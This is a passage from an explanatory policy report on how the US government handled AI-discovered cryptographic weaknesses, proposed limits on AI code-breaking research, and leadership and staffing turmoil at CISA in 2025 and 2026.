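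Schneier's warning matters because cryptographers may call an algorithm broken as soon as an attack needs fewer steps than it should. On ordinary computers, the best publicly known attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. The table shows how long different attacks would take on a hypothetical machine that performs a quadrillion steps a second.

| Steps needed | Time |
|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ | About 11 quadrillion years |
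| 2¹⁰⁰ | About 40 million years |
| 2⁸⁰ | About 38 years |

An attack needing 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be a major discovery but useless for espionage. If an attack needed only 2⁸⁰ steps, a government with a thousand of these machines could recover a key in about two weeks. Outsiders don't know which case is closer to the truth.

### How this differed from ordinary disclosure

| | Ordinary software flaw | The unpublished weaknesses |
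|---|---|---|
| Who hears first | The supplier or a coordinator | The US government |
| Remedy | A new patch | Post-quantum standards that already existed |
| Time before details come out | Often 90 days | No announced limit |
| Public information | A CVE number and a description | A general warning |

No single supplier could have fixed these weaknesses, so the companies had to report them to someone else. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, might have been the natural choice, but the companies have not said which part of the government they told first.

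The usual 90-day disclosure period would also be far too short for everyone to replace an algorithm, but waiting until they had could keep the details secret into the 2030s. The early warning was a reasonable compromise, since organisations could start switching to standards that were already available. Users can do much less with a public warning about an ordinary vulnerability that has no patch yet.

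Anthropic had been far more open in July, when it disclosed Mythos Preview's attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. The model recovered working signing keys for two test challenges within hours. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) explained that no deployed system used HAWK. Publishing the attacks therefore put nobody at risk, and it helped NIST judge the scheme.

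### Secrecy and outside review

There is a good case for withholding the method, and perhaps even the algorithm's name. A rival with a capable model could concentrate on the named algorithm instead of searching every one. But secrecy may not last long, since two companies found weaknesses separately within months and acknowledged that "American labs are not the only research labs".

The lattice results show the value of outside review. CIRG's members had two weeks with them before publication, so they could explain on the first day why an alarming result did not endanger current systems. The unpublished weaknesses have had no comparable public review. Whitehouse's confirmation is useful, but he works for an agency that received the information in secret, and he could not publish his reasons.

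Soghoian understood that the outside cryptographers who knew about the weaknesses had promised to keep quiet. He wanted officials to brief more outside cryptographers and let them speak, with NIST representing the government instead of the NSA. The group could publish a rough estimate of an attack's cost, without describing how the attack works, to help organisations decide how much disruption to accept. Soghoian worried that panic would lead to rushed upgrades, which cost more and can take important systems offline.

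Secrecy also makes it harder to set priorities. An organisation might gain time by moving to larger elliptic curves if the weakness affects only 256-bit ones, but that effort would be wasted if it affects every elliptic curve. People who own bitcoin have a similar problem, since Bitcoin's signatures use elliptic curves and the companies did not say whether those curves are at risk.

### Telling one government first

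The NSA was useful to consult because it employs many mathematicians who can check such a discovery. But it also breaks foreign codes, so it could use the weaknesses against countries that did not know about them, including to read messages it had already recorded. Officials do not appear to have said whether the discoveries went through the equities process for deciding which flaws to disclose. Soghoian asked whether the NSA had known about the weaknesses before the companies found them, a question nobody can answer without access to classified information.

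The public warning counts in the NSA's favour, since every organisation that switches becomes harder to spy on. But two private companies already knew, so the NSA could not have been sure of keeping the secret.

Britain heard about the weaknesses through its intelligence partnership with the United States. It is unclear whether other governments got the same briefing, though their banks and ministries use many of the same algorithms. Cloudflare may therefore have known more than some US allies. It would have been fairer to brief the cybersecurity agencies of several countries at the same time and agree on a date for naming the algorithms. More people would then have known about the weaknesses, but the NSA would have had less time to exploit them alone.

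### Proposed limits on AI research

On 6 December, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering restrictions on AI research into cryptography. Two unnamed people said the NSA might require security clearances for sensitive work, limit what commercial users could do and get a first look at significant findings. They also said that Anthropic had paused such research in October and Google in November. On 30 November, The Information had reported a pause at OpenAI. All three companies stopped at the NSA's request, according to *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026). By 8 December, the NSA was disputing reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

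Large companies and independent experts argued that controls on research would harm national security, as Geller (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. However, the companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Those safeguards could also hinder honest researchers, who must attack an algorithm to find out whether it is safe.

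Security clearances would also be a problem, because the US government normally gives them only to its own citizens, and many leading cryptographers are foreign. Giving the NSA the first look at findings would resemble China's rule that suppliers must tell the industry ministry about flaws within two days. It would be easier to defend if the NSA had to pass each finding to NIST and allied agencies within a fixed time.

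## Changes of leadership and staff at the US agency, 2025 to 2026

Jen Easterly stepped down as CISA's director in January 2025, as President Trump began his second term. By early December 2026 the Senate had still not confirmed a successor. In the meantime, three acting directors ran the agency, about a third of its staff left, and the White House gave other bodies some of the AI work that CISA might once have led. Many critics link the lost work to the lack of steady leadership, but staff cuts, a shutdown and the president's distrust of CISA could also explain it.

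### Acting directors and nominees

| Period | Head of CISA | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Until January 2025 | Jen Easterly | Confirmed by the Senate |
| January to May 2025 | Bridget Bean | Acting |
| May 2025 to February 2026 | Madhu Gottumukkala | Acting |
| From February 2026 | Nick Andersen | Acting |

Gottumukkala moved to another job at DHS after a series of damaging press reports. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA acting director moved to new DHS role* (2026) cites Politico stories that he had failed a counterintelligence polygraph and uploaded sensitive files to ChatGPT. The uploads were especially awkward because CISA advises others on protecting data from misuse by AI systems. A senior DHS official said he had done "a remarkable job in a thankless task" by returning CISA to its core mission.

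Andersen, who had run CISA's cybersecurity division, won praise from both parties. *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?* (Starks, 2026) reports that Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House homeland security committee, said he would gladly support Andersen's nomination. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, credited Andersen with bringing stability after "a year of chaos and incompetent leadership".

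Trump chose other people for the permanent job. His first nominee, Sean Plankey, did not get a Senate vote in 2025. Trump nominated him again in early 2026, but Plankey withdrew in April. Senators had repeatedly held up his nomination while pressing other demands, so they shared responsibility for the vacancy with the White House.

Federal law normally limits an acting director to 210 days, and by early November Andersen's time was nearly up. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Starks that a nomination would stop the 210-day clock. He doubted the White House would nominate anyone because there was "just no appetite" there for mentioning CISA to the president. About a week later, Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, security chief of the data analytics company Palantir (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead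 CISA*).

At his Senate hearing on 19 November, LoSapio promised to find the gaps the cuts had left and report back to the committee. *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses* (Matishak, 2026) reports that he also wanted to give defenders better tools, including AI. He would not say that CISA needed a larger budget, but said he would ask for one if his analysis showed a need. *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities* (Geller, 2026) described LoSapio's answers about restoring the agency as high-level.

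LoSapio also declined to say who won the 2020 presidential election, and denied that there was an attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Senators Thom Tillis, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, then said they would place holds on his nomination. The holds would stop the Senate from approving him quickly as part of a group of nominees, and could delay his confirmation until 2027, when Democrats will control the Senate. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Some in cyber industry have qualms about Trump’s latest CISA nominee* that some people in the industry had other doubts, including whether he would keep Andersen.

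### Other senior departures

CISA's chief AI officer left in 2025, and the agency had not replaced her by spring 2026, Axios reported. Bob Costello, the chief information officer who had described CISA's plans for AI-assisted testing and patching, received reassignment orders in January and February 2026. Gottumukkala was reportedly involved in the first order.

Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led CISA's vulnerability response and had called for AI companies to join the CVE programme, was also leaving. She planned to start a new job in November 2026, according to *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026). People often change jobs after six years, so her departure alone is weak evidence of trouble at CISA, but it came while AI was greatly increasing the number of flaws her team had to handle.

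CISA's infrastructure security chief moved to the White House cyber office in June, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD*.

### Staff cuts and the hiring drive

Nearly 1,000 CISA employees resigned or were fired after Trump took office, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). They included David Stern, the driving force behind an important ransomware notification programme.

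Trump's next budget proposed cutting up to $707 million more and as many as 766 full-time employees, which Axios described as another quarter of the staff. But if 1,000 people were about a third of the original workforce, roughly 2,000 remained, and 766 would be more than a third of them. The 766 may have included funded posts that were vacant, in which case the cut would have removed fewer working employees.

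Meanwhile, CISA was planning to hire.

| Date in 2026 | Hiring plans and progress |
|---|---|
| March | CISA planned to hire more than 300 people |
| Late June | The Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, promised to refill about 600 jobs |
| 9 September | About 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances |
| November | About 400 candidates were going through hiring or clearance, with at least 600 more hires planned |

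The September figure comes from *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026), and the November figures come from *U.S. cyber leadership vacuum meets the AI era* (Sabin, 2026). If all 1,000 people in the November plan started work, they would roughly replace those who had left. CISA would still have far fewer people than Mullin seemed to want, since he said in June that it had only about half the staff it needed.

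CISA does not appear to have published how many of the new recruits have started. Recruits cannot do classified work until they receive clearances. This matters because officials have shared some AI-related discoveries this year only through secret channels. The recruits will also need time to learn what their predecessors knew. Andersen's priorities included the cybersecurity division and regional staff, who work with local infrastructure operators.

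### A new National Cyber Director

The National Cyber Director advises the president from the White House and coordinates cybersecurity policy across the government. Sean Cairncross, a former Republican National Committee executive without formal cybersecurity experience, took the post in 2025. His departure became public on 19 November 2026, hours after LoSapio's hearing.

Reports differ about why Cairncross left. The timing described in DiMolfetta (2026), *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say*, suggests that he left because of a series of technology failures, including a nationwide halt to flights, a worldwide Outlook outage and disruption to the NSA's classified communications network. Matishak (2026), *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, relayed a report that the Trump aide Stephen Miller had pushed for the change, arguing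 that Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. Both accounts could be true if the outages gave his critics an opportunity to push for his removal.

Officials said there was no sign that a coordinated cyberattack had caused the outages. Andersen thought the attention to flaws found by AI might have distracted organisations from preparing for other kinds of failure (Starks, 2026, *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*).

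Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, became acting director when Cairncross left. On 23 November, the White House said Trump would nominate her for the permanent post. A nominee cannot also be acting director, so Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over in the meantime, as Starks (2026) explained in *Kirsten Davies to become national cyber director nominee*. Davies has more relevant experience than Cairncross did, because she has led cybersecurity work at several large companies.

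None of these posts appears to have changed hands again by early December, so CISA and the National Cyber Director's office both had acting heads when the government announced the weaknesses in cryptography and warned of AI-run attacks on public bodies.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Clayton already chaired the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI's security risks that Trump announced on 4 October. Trump said the task force would "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI companies, civil society groups and critical infrastructure operators, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026).

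That overlaps with work CISA was already doing. CISA had run exercises with AI companies and advised infrastructure operators for years, but it had no visible part in the new task force. Geller found that a month later CISA was still absent from public discussion of the task force.

CISA's absence from the task force does not mean that the White House had excluded it from AI security altogether. The agency may have contributed privately, and it continued to work on AI with other agencies. Less than two weeks after Trump's announcement, for example, it co-published the guidance on containing models under test.

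A public role still matters to companies that need help. A water company that finds an AI agent has broken into its control systems might contact CISA because it knows the agency's regional staff, or the task force because Trump chose that group to lead coordination. If the two do not share information quickly, CISA could miss the chance to warn other water companies.

Clayton now leads both the task force and the White House cyber office, which could help coordination. A former CISA official told Sabin that this arrangement could also concentrate more authority in the White House. A senior administration official replied that Clayton intended to stay only until the Senate confirmed Davies, and that his existing jobs overlapped with cybersecurity.

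### AI work that moved, slowed or continued

| Work | What changed |
|---|---|
| Coordinating CISA's use of AI | The chief AI officer's post stood empty for months |
| Searching for flaws with Mythos | CISA got access two months after the model's launch |
| Coordinating reports of flaws found by AI | The Treasury took the lead |
| Coordinating government contact with AI companies and infrastructure operators | The Super Intelligence Force took the lead |
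| Requiring reports of serious cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems | CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the rule |

CISA's other work continued throughout the vacancy. Under Gottumukkala, CISA and Australia led work on a guide to AI in industrial equipment. Under Andersen, CISA issued Directive 26-04, began searching government code with Mythos and warned organisations about attack frameworks that use AI agents. It also finished its guide to logging and published a new strategy. In September, it was finalising the incident-reporting rule and building a new structure for coordinating with industry, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026).

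This record suggests that CISA's AI work did not collapse without a confirmed director, but publications only partly measure what an agency can do. A few experts can write a directive for a hundred other agencies, while helping those agencies check thousands of devices for intruders takes many more people.

### Critics and the administration's replies

Several former officials thought CISA had lost influence when the government needed its knowledge most. Michael Daniel, the former White House official, told Axios that CISA would normally explain to policymakers how threats were changing and how industry was responding, but that it now lacked "the bench strength" to do so. Suzanne Spaulding, who led the DHS office that became CISA, said the agency should be helping to develop the government's plan instead of waiting for orders.

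Easterly wanted CISA to work with AI developers and foreign partners to find and fix the most serious flaws in infrastructure before attackers could use them. James Lewis, a former US cyber diplomat, thought a secondary role for CISA, focused on cybersecurity, was probably the best anyone could hope for.

An industry source told Axios that many of the remaining employees were experienced, but that the cuts and uncertainty had made it harder for companies to know whom to give threat intelligence to. The source said employees also seemed to have less authority to coordinate with industry and other agencies. A former senior official told Axios that constant turnover had left the country with "no cyber leadership team in place".

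White House spokesperson Liz Huston replied that Trump had made cybersecurity "a top national security priority". She pointed to the Super Intelligence Force and Davies's nomination, and said the whole government was working to secure the country's digital infrastructure. Her answer fits the administration's decision to spread the work among several bodies, but she did not say whether companies know which one to contact.

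CISA said it fully supported LoSapio and that he had the technical and leadership experience to strengthen the country's defences. LoSapio argued that spending money on the right things reduces risk more reliably than spending more. This is reasonable, but it would take an assessment like the one he promised to show whether CISA's cuts had removed waste or useful work. Some experts had questioned how well CISA protected critical infrastructure even before the cuts, so the agency was not necessarily effective at its earlier staffing level.

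Neither side has much data. Daniel and Spaulding know from experience how CISA used to take part in policymaking, so they are better placed to judge its loss of influence than whether that loss led to more breaches. The administration's examples are mainly new appointments and a new task force, which do not show that defences have improved.

### Why timing is weak evidence of cause

Too much changed at once for a before-and-after comparison to isolate the effect of new leadership. Easterly left the same month Trump revoked Biden's AI order. Andersen took over in February 2026, during a DHS shutdown, and Anthropic announced Mythos about six weeks later. If CISA did less of any kind of work that spring, the new director, missing staff, lost working days and a sudden increase in demand could all have contributed.

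The vacancy and the loss of work may also share a cause. A source familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that the president associates CISA with Chris Krebs, its former director, who called the 2020 election the most secure ever. If that association made Trump slow to fill the job and inclined to give tasks to other agencies, the two would coincide even if the vacancy had no effect.

**White House priorities** best explain why work moved elsewhere, because the president himself put the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse and announced the task force. Montgomery said that Senate confirmation helps an agency's head compete for its priorities within the government. A confirmed CISA director might have argued against these decisions, but the president could still have overruled them.

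Staff and budget cuts are the most likely cause of problems that take people to solve, such as companies not knowing anyone at CISA to call. The cuts may also explain why the chief AI officer's post stayed empty, though CISA has not given a reason. CISA issued demanding rules despite the cuts, but having fewer staff and less money could limit its ability to help agencies follow them.

The February 2026 shutdown could have delayed projects then under way, since agencies must send many employees home when their funding lapses. CISA does not appear to have published a list of AI projects it delayed. The shutdown cannot have caused the chief AI officer's departure in 2025 or CISA's failure to finish the reporting rule by October 2025, both of which came before it.

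The lack of a permanent director probably reduced CISA's influence, but there is little evidence for this. Andersen took part in early White House calls with companies about Mythos and similar models, but one source told Axios he had little influence on the process. That could be because he was only acting director, or because the White House had already decided to rely on others.

A permanent director might also have pressed harder for access to Mythos, but could not have settled Anthropic's legal dispute with the government.

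Comparing the acting directors with each other is more informative. Gottumukkala and Andersen both lacked Senate confirmation and ran a depleted agency, but people described their periods in charge very differently. John Zangardi, a former DHS chief information officer, told Starks that CISA was "getting much better under Nick" and that morale had risen. The difference suggests an acting director's abilities can matter a good deal, though the comparison is imperfect because Andersen also had a secretary who promised to rebuild the workforce.

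CISA gave no detection rates for its AI pilot even under Easterly, so the turnover cannot explain the agency's reluctance to publish results. A confirmed director would not necessarily publish more.

### A comparison with Britain

Richard Horne has led Britain's NCSC since October 2024, while CISA has had four heads. In November 2026 the two agencies warned of AI-run attacks within a week of each other. Neither published a count of the attacks, so the public got no better figures from the NCSC despite its steadier leadership.

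It may have made communication clearer. The NCSC gave a single account of the weaknesses in current cryptography, while the NSA's notice and the joint US statement seemed to conflict. This fits the complaint that the United States lacks a consistent voice on cybersecurity, but it is only one case, and the NSA controlled much of the secret information.

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of leadership, because the agencies have different powers and only CISA worked under a president who resented it. A White House decision could reduce CISA's influence even if its chief were as settled in the job as Horne.

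### The requested investigation

In August 2026, Thompson and other House Democrats asked the GAO to examine how the staff and programme cuts had affected CISA's work. They wrote that little was known about the effects or how CISA had replaced the lost knowledge. The GAO may have a new head by the time it reports. LoSapio's hearing also considered Eric Ueland's nomination to lead the GAO, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Nominations* (2026).

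Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and plan close oversight of CISA's cuts, according to *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026). They could ask CISA for records that distinguish between the possible causes better than public statements can. If teams that lost half their staff fell much further behind than teams that lost few, during the same months and under the same director, the cuts would be the likely reason. If every team slowed only during the shutdown and then recovered, the lapse in funding would be a better explanation. Records of who attended White House meetings and which of CISA's proposals succeeded could show whether the agency gained or lost influence when its director changed.
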